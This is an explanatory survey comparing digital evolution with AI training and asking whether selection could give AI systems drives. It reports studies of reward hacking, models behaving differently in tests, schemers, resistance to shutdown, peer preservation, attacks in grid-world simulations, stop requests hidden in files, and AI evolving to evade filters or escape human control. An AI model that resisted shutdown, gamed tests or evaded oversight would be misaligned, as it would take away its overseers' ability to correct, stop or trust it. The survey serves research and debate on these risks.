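Mutations that raise the loss disappear and those that lower it remain, so the parameters drift downhill. If the mutations have a typical size σ, each parameter changes on average by

−(σ/√(2π)) × (slope for that parameter / overall steepness)

per attempt. This is gradient descent with the overall steepness divided out, and random variation makes individual runs wander around the average path. If the procedure sometimes accepts a mutation that raises the loss, by a standard rule from physics, the average becomes ordinary gradient descent.

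Whitelam and colleagues checked the result with networks that learned to draw a sine wave. One had 90 parameters, and another had eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. In both, the average of many mutating networks closely followed the network trained by gradient descent, provided the mutations were small enough.

The correspondence becomes exact only as mutations shrink toward zero, and it requires that a network's loss depend only on its parameters. Tierra meets neither condition. Flipping a single bit could turn Ray's ancestor into a parasite, which is a large change, and the parasite's success depended on how many hosts were nearby. The procedure also needs only one network, with no population or self-copying. The proof therefore covers evolution by a written score but leaves out most of what made Tierra interesting.

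Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, offers a more general comparison. He divides any change from learning or selection into four parts:

change = metric × force + bias + noise.

The force is how strongly performance depends on a trait. In natural selection, the metric is how much the trait varies in the population. In the interruption example, the force under both methods is the reward advantage of 0.1. Selection multiplies this by roughly *p*(1 − *p*), while the policy gradient multiplies it by the square of that, which is why rare behaviours spread so much more slowly under the policy gradient.

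Frank says this law is a way of writing down change, not an empirical hypothesis. It can show where two processes differ, but it cannot predict which drives either will produce. Whitelam and colleagues provide better evidence that it often matters little whether a network is trained by mutation or by calculated gradients. Two networks trained in these different ways should end up alike on average if they start alike, learn from the same score and change in small steps. The more important differences between Tierra and a language model are therefore in what, if anything, earns a score and what the system starts with.

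### Mutating a language model

Researchers have also trained language models by mutation. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained models on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. In each round, the software made 30 randomly altered versions of the model, scored their answers, and moved the original's parameters towards the alterations that scored better.

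Random mutation can evidently train large networks, at least on the puzzles that Qiu and colleagues used. It raised the share of puzzles solved by a model with three billion parameters from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best standard reinforcement learning method they tried reached 32.5%. A larger model from the same family went from 31.2% to 66.8%, compared with 55.1% for the best standard method.

However, this method is less like natural selection than it sounds. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) reports cases in which every altered version did worse than its parent, yet the parent improved during training. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a parameter *x* gives a score of 10 + 2*x* − 4*x*², and the parent has *x* = 0 and scores 10. Altered versions at *x* = 1 and *x* = −1 score 8 and 4. Ordinary selection would keep the parent unchanged. The software instead moves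 the parent slightly towards the better of the two, to *x* = 0.1, which scores 10.16.

This may not fully explain the results, because 30 altered versions seem far too few to estimate the slope for billions of parameters. Still, the method can improve a model even when no altered version is better than the original. Tierra and Avida cannot do this, because their programs pass on only code that exists.

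The choice of method also has some effect on behaviour. Qiu and colleagues report that standard reinforcement learning tended to exploit flaws in the reward unless they added a penalty, while their own method did so less. They think this is because their method improves the average score of many altered versions of the network, which is harder to do by exploiting a flaw. They also describe an earlier experiment, with a network of nearly 167,000 parameters, in which a similar method produced networks that tolerated random changes better. Avida populations with high mutation rates evolved a similar tolerance for a similar reason.

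### Pope's case against the comparison

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks people can learn almost nothing about AI training from human evolution. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky argued that training an AI system towards one goal could leave it with another, just as evolution selected people for leaving descendants but they came to want other things, such as ice cream.

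Pope replies in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) that the argument confuses two levels of learning. Natural selection changes the genome, which sets up a brain and its system of rewards. The brain then learns most of its preferences during life, and children do not inherit what their parents learned. Gradient descent changes a network's parameters, which correspond to the connections in a brain, while the genome corresponds to the code that runs the training.

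On this account, modern people are new learners who are rewarded directly for eating ice cream, not a system that learned to want gazelle meat and later encountered ice cream. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence about whether a single trained model will behave differently after its release.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) applies the same idea to sudden leaps in ability. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly broaden and earlier safety methods stop working. Human abilities grew quickly by evolutionary standards, which Pope attributes to culture. Pope roughly estimates that a brain makes two learning updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Before culture, death erased nearly all of this learning. Once people could pass on even one part in 10,000, knowledge grew about 100,000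 times faster than evolution could change genes. AI developers do not erase a model's learning after each small adjustment, so they have no similar waste to eliminate.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He argued that if people had mostly tried to spread their genes, and their abilities had grown gradually, everyone would have found that reassuring about AI, so what actually happened must be at least slightly worrying. Pope answered that an observation supports a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to a general tendency towards sudden leaps. If the human leap was ten times as likely with such a tendency as without it, the chance rises to 81%. If the peculiarities of human evolution made the leap nearly certain either way, as Pope believes, the chance stays at about 30%.

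Pope's reply is sound as reasoning about evidence, but it depends on his claim that the leap was nearly certain anyway. His arguments about preferences are more relevant to drives, but they apply less well to digital organisms than to people. Ray's parasite did not learn during its life, and it ran the same code that selection preserved. In this respect it is more like a network under gradient descent than like a person. Batali and Grundy's agents fit Pope's description better because they learned from evolved signals, which differed from the fitness values much as human tastes differ from reproductive success.

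Pope's practical advice about the ice cream problem is less convincing. He recommends not rewarding AI systems for bad actions, while admitting that this isn't easy. In the comments on *My Objections*, one reader replied that a system might find a bad action that was never available in training, just as people found ice cream. Another pointed out that two different preferences can fit all the training examples and lead to different actions only in a new situation. Even if developers never reward a bad action they can see, they may be unable to tell which preference the model learned.

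Newer models may also come closer to the two levels in Pope's argument, because they can write long chains of reasoning before they answer. One reader of his second essay suggested that this reasoning resembles learning within a lifetime. Another replied that training can adjust a model based on the content of its reasoning, whereas evolution cannot write an animal's experiences into its genes. The model also keeps its parameters from one chain of reasoning to the next. These differences make the comparison with a human lifetime fairly weak.

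### Three motives behind the same behaviour

Pope also doubts that training usually gives a system the goal of scoring well. He says language models predict text without wanting to, much as water runs downhill without looking for ways to get lower. For instance, a model told in its prompt that its choices will affect its future training data does not simply pick the text that is easiest to predict.

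The AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris take a more open view of what training might produce. Their behavioral selection model, published in December 2025, starts from the actions that training reinforces and works back to the motives that could cause them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of them, uses the term "cognitive pattern" for whatever inside a network drives its behaviour. Under the model, a pattern is more likely to influence the finished system if it causes actions during training that lead training to keep it.

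The follow-up describes three kinds of pattern that could succeed:

- **Fitness-seekers** pursue reward, or influence after training, for its own sake.
- **Schemers** have some other long-term goal and behave well in training to gain the power to pursue it later.
- **Kludges** are collections of narrower aims that happened to work in training, such as pleasing the user or getting a program through its tests.

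In the interruption example, a reward-seeker, a schemer and a kludge could all avoid interruption, so the reward would reinforce all three. After training, they might behave differently. The reward-seeker might accept an interruption that didn't reduce its reward. The schemer would resist if stopping threatened its long-term goal. The kludge might keep avoiding interruptions out of habit, whether or not this served a purpose.

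Most evolved programs in Tierra and Avida are closest to kludges. The Avida program that counted its steps, for example, did not represent copying or survival in any way that could have helped it on unfamiliar paths. A language model can represent its own training, because people write about how AI training works. This makes schemers possible in principle, though the behavioral selection model does not establish that training produces them.

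The model lists motives that are compatible with a reward but does not by itself show how likely each one is. Their likelihood depends partly on which motives gradient descent finds first and which ideas pretraining has already supplied. According to the follow-up, the model also leaves out reflection, which may turn out to be the main influence on what AI systems want. The follow-up predicts that AI motives will keep changing after release, particularly if systems gain better memory and communicate more with one another.

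### Exploiting the measure

One lesson from digital evolution does carry over to AI training. A process that improves a score often raises it in ways its designers did not intend. Lehman and colleagues group many of their anecdotes under misspecified fitness functions, where the score did not match what the researcher wanted. They compare the results to stories in which a genie takes a wish too literally.

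In AI training, people call this reward hacking. Suppose developers reward a model for writing a program that passes ten automatic tests. If the model can see the expected answers, it can write a program that simply prints them. That earns the same reward as solving the problem, so the policy gradient reinforces it just as strongly. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* mentions this trick and flattering users, and notes that current AI systems often engage in reward hacking.

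Reward hacking requires only that the process can find the unintended solution and that the solution scores well. It does not require a body, a struggle to survive or a wish to cheat. In Tierra, a program gained processor time in a similar way by claiming twice the memory it needed, although it exploited a rule for dividing time rather than a score. Reward hacking is therefore good evidence that training favours whatever scores well on the measure it uses, but weaker evidence that a system has a general desire for reward, because a crude workaround can produce the same behaviour.

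### When a language model recognises a test

People often compare language models that recognise tests with Charles Ofria's Avida programs, which stopped copying when they met his test's inputs. In system cards, the safety reports published with new models, developers have described models writing in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. If models behave better when they recognise a test, the test's results will be too optimistic.

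Ofria's programs had inherited a response to particular numbers and needed no concept of testing. A language model may have read thousands of descriptions of AI evaluations during pretraining, so it could use clues such as an implausible company name to recognise a test unlike any in its training. It could also recognise a test without behaving differently, whereas Ofria's programs recognised a test only in the sense that they behaved differently in it.

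Ofria's test also decided which programs stayed in the population. A safety test at the end of training doesn't change a model's parameters, so it can't have produced the model's ability to recognise the test. But developers can create a similar pressure if they use test results to choose which models to release. Suppose they have 20 versions of a model. Two behave well everywhere, two behave well only when they recognise a test, and 16 behave badly everywhere. If those 16 fail the test and are discarded, the versions that behave well only when they recognise a test rise from 10% of the total to 50%, although nobody rewarded them for recognising it.

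Training can produce the same difference between behaviour in tests and behaviour elsewhere, and can do so more directly. If developers penalise a harmful action only in artificial scenarios, the policy gradient discourages it in those scenarios. The model may generalise and avoid the action everywhere, or it may avoid it only where signs of a test appear, and both outcomes would earn the same reward in training.

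Researchers can investigate this by removing the clues and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Ofria solved his problem by measuring copying speed in the population itself. The equivalent for a language model is to monitor it in real use. But a harmful action there may do damage before anyone can respond, whereas Ofria could delete a fast-copying program without harming anyone.

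## What happens when trained language models are put under scarcity or selection?

A finished language model can come under selection even if nobody changes its parameters. Developers usually give a model a system prompt, a text that describes its role and precedes every conversation. The same model can behave quite differently under different prompts, and prompts are easy to copy and alter, so a population of prompts can evolve.

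### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. A typical problem was (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer. One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer. The other had no fines but charged agents 1 unit for each token they wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the software removed it, picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and had Claude rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation" for a new agent.

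Under these prices, most of the first agents were heading for bankruptcy. In the market with fines, an agent had to get 80% of its answers right to break even. The first agents got 37% right, so they lost an average of 215 units per round, enough to bankrupt an agent in its fifth round. In the other market, an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer, but the first agents used 309.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times. The table gives the averages.

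| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The neutral condition had no money. In each round, the software removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen agents. Prompts still varied and new agents inherited them, but no prompt had an advantage. Ray could only imagine such a comparison for Tierra. Here, the researchers could switch selection off because the software did the copying.

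Claude's rewriting may well have changed the prompts in a particular direction even without selection, since accuracy in the neutral condition rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, that rise was not statistically significant, but selection probably doesn't account for the whole increase to 94% in the market with fines. The token market gives stronger evidence that selection had an effect, because accuracy and token use both fell there, while they tended to rise without selection.

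Family trees also showed selection. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the agents in the last round descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

### A habit of saying little

Accuracy collapsed in the token market because the model makes more mistakes when it writes out less of its working, and not because any rule rewarded wrong answers. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82, and it was almost as strong in the neutral condition, so it came from the model and not from selection. Biologists call such traits correlated, meaning that selection on one also changes the other. The evolved prompts in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the other market included "Double-check your calculations".

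The agents could not have been strategising, because Pilgrim and colleagues never told them how the market paid or that they could go bankrupt. They did not learn whether their answers were right, and they remembered nothing between rounds. Claude received no information about the market when it rewrote prompts. The prices affected the population only by determining which prompts the software copied, much as Ofria's test affected his Avida programs.

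Agents in the token market evolved a frugal habit, not a drive to survive. Writing little helped them stay solvent there, but the same habit would ruin them in the market with fines, where an agent with 10% accuracy would lose an average of 350 units per round and go bankrupt in its third. A prompt that requires silence would not make the agent change its behaviour as its balance fell. "Silence is mandatory" has a function in the selected-effect sense, because prompts like it spread by saving tokens, but an agent with that prompt has no general tendency to stay in the market.

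Even in the last round, the average agent was not frugal enough to break even, using 160 tokens and losing 60 units per answer. The prompts might have become more extreme with more rounds.

The experiment used one model and one kind of problem, and the researchers adjusted some settings after a pilot run. They acknowledge that their design resembles an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function. The software ranked agents by profit and copied the most profitable ones, so the market is closer to selective breeding by an explicit score than to Tierra.

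### Small language models that write out their own code

In another experiment, the models did part of the copying. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, built organisms out of very small language models, each trained on little more than its own genome. The genome is a text that also works as a program, and it reproduces as follows:

1. The software gives the model a fixed phrase, and the model responds by writing out its genome, sometimes with errors.
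2. The software runs this text as a program, which trains a new model on the same text.
3. The new model writes out the genome in turn, including any errors that did not break the program.

A language model wrote the first genome, so the copying had a designer. But the organisms had no pretraining on human text, so they had no stories about survival to imitate.

Hintze began with a deliberately poor copier and gave each of 100 organisms the same computing budget per generation. Each organism used part of its budget to train itself and the rest to produce offspring. The ancestor's budget allowed 24 offspring, but in one count only 2 were exact copies. A mutation that widened the network and another that made it learn faster then spread through the population. A descendant with both left 25 offspring, 21 of them exact. Over 16 generations, the average share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to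 92%.

In an earlier version of the experiment, Hintze chose parents by how few resources they used in training, without checking whether their offspring worked. This favoured a mutant that barely trained its model, and it took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

In another design, organisms copied their parameters directly, introducing random changes. Of 100 populations at the highest mutation rate, most died out, but 12 evolved a way to turn mutation off. Their copies then worked reliably but could no longer adapt. Hintze also followed single lineages that carried material irrelevant to reproduction. One lineage could answer 100 factual questions at the start but only 84 after 300 steps, because nothing removed the mutations that damaged this knowledge.

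### A grid world with death in it

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents run by ordinary pretrained models at risk of death, but did not subject the models to selection. The agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid, where moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and a food source gave 50. The prompt explained that agents died when they ran out of energy and that they could share energy or kill other agents to take theirs, but it did not tell them to survive.

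When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, although each birth used 150 units of energy. In the first of two harder tests, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. In the second, the researchers told an agent to fetch treasure from the north, across a poisoned area that they said would soon kill it. The table shows how often each model attacked, shared or headed for the treasure. For the "game" column, the researchers added a sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game.

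| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked in a "game" | Headed for treasure through poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
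| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |

Masumori and Ikegami describe the attacks as evidence of genuine survival instincts. But five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away. They don't report the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six per model. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials by default and one of six in the "game". A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

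If the word "game" does reduce attacks, that fits two explanations of the attacks equally well. One is a survival instinct, since people also become less desperate when they learn that a danger is imaginary. The other is that the model is continuing a story in whatever way its genre suggests.

The treasure test is also ambiguous because an agent that expected to die on the way could hold back only because it would never reach the treasure. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models headed for the treasure every time, so the poison deterred some of them. But the three that always entered the poison advanced only about 7 cells, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, presumably because it killed them.

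These experiments include births and deaths but not selection for survival. Every agent in a run used the same model and rules, and Masumori and Ikegami describe no inherited differences between parents and offspring. If a cautious agent outlived a reckless one, its offspring were no more cautious. The researchers therefore look to pretraining for an explanation, suggesting that people's writing about decisions and resources is full of reasoning that favours survival.

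Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, calls this kind of inheritance "genetic memory". In a similar world, 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet attacked one another 76 times in one 60-turn run and 85 times in another. Neither Claude model had attacked in Masumori and Ikegami's two-agent trials. When agents competed for mates instead of food, there were no attacks, but that was a single run on a smaller grid, so it is weak evidence about mating. Still, the variation suggests that the rules of the world matter as much as any fixed instinct in the model.

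### Models that keep working after a request to stop

The best-known evidence of self-preservation in language models comes from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour. The philosopher David Thorstad summarises the study in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

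An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the resistance rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers added that this applied even if the task remained unfinished, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports a higher maximum of 97% resistance despite explicit instructions, so the instruction's exact wording or placement probably matters a lot.

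*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up with newer models, inserted requests to stop into recorded coding sessions and examined what the model did next. The 63,000 tests covered seven models and six different requests. A model could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from its operator.

Most responses complied, with average non-compliance rates of 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% across the three collections of sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7%, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. In separate tests without the signature check, the rate reached 47.5% for Qwen and 23.0% for Fable 5. The tests differ too much from Palisade's to conclude that newer models resist less. Biyani and colleagues recorded whether a model agreed to stop, rather than whether it interfered with a mechanism for stopping it.

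### Unclear instructions, unfinished work and human text

If models resist shutdown because their instructions conflict, clearer instructions should stop the resistance, and in Palisade's study they largely did. Thorstad reports that when Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, told three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them, which should provoke any strong drive to survive. The models could still have a weak drive that instructions override, but these experiments give no particular reason to suspect one.

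Some models also doubt that a request is genuine. In one of Biyani and colleagues' three collections, this was the most common reason models gave for not complying, accounting for 38.6% of non-compliant responses. Such doubts can be sensible. When the researchers hid unauthorised stop requests in files that the models read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen obeyed none. The caution that protected Qwen from these requests may also partly explain its resistance to genuine ones.

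Doubt can't explain every case, because some models refused to stop after confirming the signature. Many wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. A second explanation is that training rewards models for finishing tasks, so they may treat a shutdown as another obstacle. If so, they should resist less when there is nothing left to finish. In the tests with the signature check, models in all three collections did fail to comply least often when the request announced that the task was cancelled. In recorded sessions with real developers, they failed to comply with 0.3% of these requests, compared with 2.7% of plain requests to stop. However, the rate in those sessions was only 0.4% for requests from a human overseer that didn't cancel the task, so unfinished work is not the whole explanation.

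Other evidence about training is less direct. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback. The study relied on questionnaires, and that kind of training rewards answers people like, not task completion itself. The 2026 paper also cautions that choosing to avoid shutdown does not demonstrate a motive of self-preservation.

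A third possibility is that models imitate the self-preservation described in human text. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models on replies that argued against shutdown, for instance because it would destroy working relationships. In one of 36 new test scenarios, a model argued clearly for its own continuation, though it did not refuse or deceive. Text can evidently teach this behaviour without any reward for surviving, but the researchers wrote these replies to teach it, and ordinary human writing may have a much weaker effect.

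Imitation could also explain why models sometimes protect each other. Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study of this "peer preservation", which became more common when models had information about other models in the scenario. One suggested explanation is that models have learned from human text how people protect those they care about. A drive for self-preservation alone would not predict this as readily.

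*Existential Indifference* describes a test by Migliarini and colleagues designed to isolate a model's preference for itself. The model judges whether one system should replace another, first as the current system and then as the replacement. If it exaggerates the drawbacks of switching only when it would lose its place, the task alone can't explain the difference, though imitation still could, because people argue this way too.

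### Which of these studies contain selection

An experiment can test whether selection creates drives only if its population meets Lewontin's conditions. The table sorts the experiments by whether they have heritable variation and differential copying, and separately by whether they include a risk of deletion.

| Experiment | Heritable variation | Differential copying | Risk of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
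| Pilgrim and colleagues, markets | Yes, in prompts | Yes, the software copies profitable agents | Yes, through bankruptcy |
| Pilgrim and colleagues, neutral condition | Yes, in prompts | Only by chance | Yes, at random |
| Hintze, population of 100 | Yes, in genomes | Yes, accurate copiers leave more working offspring | No; every organism lasts one generation |
| Masumori and Ikegami | None described | Agents can reproduce, but without inherited differences | Yes, through loss of energy or attack |
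| Pasichnyk, competition for mates | Yes, in strength, speed and similar attributes, but not in the model | Yes, agents choose mates | Yes, but food is easy to get |
| Shutdown tests | No | No | A warning or request to stop |

The market and Hintze's population are therefore the experiments most directly relevant to selection. They support the narrower claim that selection favours useful traits when variation can produce them, but the traits it favoured here were brevity, careful arithmetic and accurate copying. Neither experiment gave individual self-preservation much opportunity to evolve, because the market's agents could not see their balances and Hintze's organisms could not extend their lives.

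A better test would show agents their balances and offer them several ways to avoid bankruptcy. After the prompts had evolved, researchers could remove the method the agents usually relied on. If the agents then found another way to stay solvent more often than agents from a neutral population did, that would be evidence that selection had produced something broader than a habit. Separating the effect of selection from that of danger would still require the four-group design described earlier.

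The grid worlds and shutdown tests are more relevant to whether drives require selection. The models showed some self-protective behaviour, although no one had bred them to survive in those settings. If that behaviour counts as a drive, a system can acquire one through training on text or rewards for finishing tasks. But the tests don't clearly show drives arising without selection, because the models learned from the writing of people, who evolved to avoid death.

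## Could AI systems come under natural selection without human control?

In 2019 Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued that there is no reason to expect AI systems to develop human-like drives for dominance. As Boudry and Friederich summarise the argument in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), people have such drives because natural selection favoured ancestors who had them, whereas AI systems do not come from natural selection. *Instrumental succession*, a more recent paper, also criticises the assumption that advanced AI will behave like a living organism.

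The argument assumes that only selection produces such drives and that AI systems are not under selection. Digital organisms provide little evidence for the first premise, because experiments on them cannot rule out other origins. Stephen Omohundro rejected that premise in 2008, arguing that self-preservation helps a system reach almost any goal, so capable AI systems will tend to preserve themselves whether or not they evolved. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks rejected the second premise. If he is right, the theory that Zador and LeCun found reassuring is a reason to worry that AI systems will develop such drives.

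### Competition between developers

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection produces selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. The argument does not require AI systems to copy themselves. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) applies Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to the AI industry as a whole: many developers make systems that differ from one another, new systems keep features of earlier ones, and competition determines which features become common.

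Suppose two versions of an AI agent do the same office work, but one stops to ask for permission and the other does not. If companies find the second version slightly more productive, they will install more copies of it. Over many rounds of replacement, even a small advantage would let the second version replace the first, although no company wanted agents that avoid asking. *Introduction to ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2024), a set of lecture slides, lists self-preservation, deception and power-seeking as traits that could spread because they help a system's information propagate.

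Selection can also favour helping others, as Hamilton's rule shows. Hendrycks thinks this is unlikely to protect people, because altruism usually evolves between relatives or between partners who can return each other's help, and he doubts that advanced AI systems would have either relationship with us. He accepts that worldwide coordination could prevent the competition that drives this selection.

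The weak point in the argument is the claim that selection would make AI systems selfish. In the Avida experiments of Vostinar and colleagues, self-destruction spread because it helped relatives, so selection does not always favour self-preservation. Whether it favours selfish AI systems depends on which traits get them copied, and companies and their customers strongly influence that.

### More and less Darwinian evolution

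Lewontin's conditions are a minimum, and populations that meet them can evolve in very different ways. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith compares such populations along several dimensions, including how accurately their members are copied and whether success depends on an individual's own features or on luck. Boudry and Friederich use this framework to argue that AI development is a marginal case of natural selection. The table compares Tierra and the models that companies sell on some of these dimensions.

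| Dimension | Tierra | Commercial AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Size of changes | Mostly small, such as one flipped bit | Often large redesigns |
| Source of changes | Random errors | Mostly engineers who can partly predict the effects |
| Inheritance | Usually from one parent | From earlier models and competitors' ideas |
| What determines the number of copies | The program's code and its neighbours | People's decisions about what to build, release and use |

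Boudry and Friederich consider the engineers' foresight the most important difference. They also argue that selection weakens when developers borrow freely from one another, because there are no longer separate lines of descent for it to act on.

By contrast, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels expect borrowing to make AI evolution faster, and they compare it to the way bacteria pick up genes from other bacteria, according to *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* in The Brighter Side of News. Both views can be true. Borrowing makes a whole model a poor unit of selection, but a prompt or add-on module that moves easily between models can spread by itself, much as a gene for antibiotic resistance can.

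A process can be less Darwinian and still be unsafe, because Godfrey-Smith's dimensions describe how a population changes, not which traits will spread. Boudry and Friederich therefore need a second argument, about what people select for.

### Breeding for docility

Their second argument compares AI development to the domestication of animals. People can breed animals for obedience and against aggression, and the animals are then still competing, but to be the most obedient. A poodle's genes spread because people like fluffy dogs. Those genes are "selfish" in the same technical sense as a wolf's, but that does not make the poodle selfish.

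Developers and customers mostly want AI systems that are helpful and inoffensive. In a popular version of the argument, written for Human Progress, Boudry points out that people controlled the change from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and that it did not result from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild.

This is a good answer to the claim that competition by itself breeds selfishness. It is less reassuring about harm in general, because breeders often get traits they did not choose. In the market experiment, for example, charging agents for writing also made their answers less accurate. Pilgrim and colleagues say the result resembles the selfish behaviour that Hendrycks describes, since the agents kept their costs low while giving useless answers, but no agent was pursuing its own interest. They also list Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao among those who warn about AI evolution. Ramsey and Tao's 2026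 paper in *Philosophy of Science* is titled "Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous", and the market result is at least one example of how evolutionary AI could cause harm without selfishness.

Boudry and Friederich qualify their reassurance by conceding that superintelligent AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could pose "a grave danger to human societies". They call this going feral, after domestic animals that return to the wild. The dispute since then has mostly been about how close AI systems are to going feral.

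### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS). In the abstract, they distinguish two ways AI systems could evolve. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Müller and colleagues claim that selfish copying in an ecosystem "reliably" leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, and that very simple systems are enough to show this.

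Tierra, one of their main examples of an ecosystem, supports only part of this claim. Parasites often died out, hyper-parasites appeared only in some runs, and both depended on Ray's decision to let programs run each other's code. Exploitation can therefore evolve without anyone rewarding it, but whether it does depends strongly on the rules of the environment, so designers have more influence than the word "reliably" suggests.

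The behavior Ray called deception in Tierra resembles ordinary deception only in its effect on what gets copied, so it is poor evidence about how a language model would treat people.

### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues also doubt that human breeders would stay in control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, explains why. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which did not affect people's ability to control the animals' reproduction. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or escape.

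In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that people have improved chess computers for decades without making them harder to control. In his view, a desire for self-preservation does not come with intelligence; someone has to program it, or it has to evolve over thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess example shows that a system can be good at a task without having a drive. But unlike a chess computer, an agent that writes software and operates servers could affect where its program runs and how many copies exist. Greater ability would not give such an agent a motive, but it would increase the range of behaviour that variation can produce. Selection can then favour a trait that variation could not produce before, as it did in Avida when EQU evolved from the parts of simpler tasks.

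Simple traits can also evolve in fewer than "thousands of generations." One flipped bit produced Tierra's first parasite, and Schmidgall and Hays's pole-balancing networks learned to avoid death after about 300 networks. These were narrow habits, so Boudry may still be right that a broad drive for self-preservation takes much longer to evolve from nothing. But language models have already learned from human text how people and fictional machines try to survive.

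Müller and colleagues also argue that many people now act as selectors. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose parameters are public. A social media platform may select models that hold users' attention, and a criminal may select models that evade filters. Boudry answers that this is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners bred animals without a central plan, and their different tastes produced many kinds of dog. Varied preferences should therefore make it less likely that all AI systems become selfish in the same way.

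His answer works for traits on which people's tastes differ, but less well for pressures they share, such as the cost of running a model. When a criminal breeds an AI system to evade filters, a human intends the result, but the system still evolves an ability to evade control. That ability could help its descendants if they later escaped from the criminal too.

### The exchange of letters

Boudry condensed these criticisms into a letter to PNAS, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in July in *Reply to Boudry*. They had asked in their original paper whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", and Boudry had objected that the COVID-19 virus, unlike any AI system, came from a lineage with a long history in the wild. They replied that their point was that people knew how new animal diseases could reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly. They also invoked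 the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against irreversible harm. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responded that precaution also does harm, citing people who died because countries avoided nuclear power and burned fossil fuels instead.

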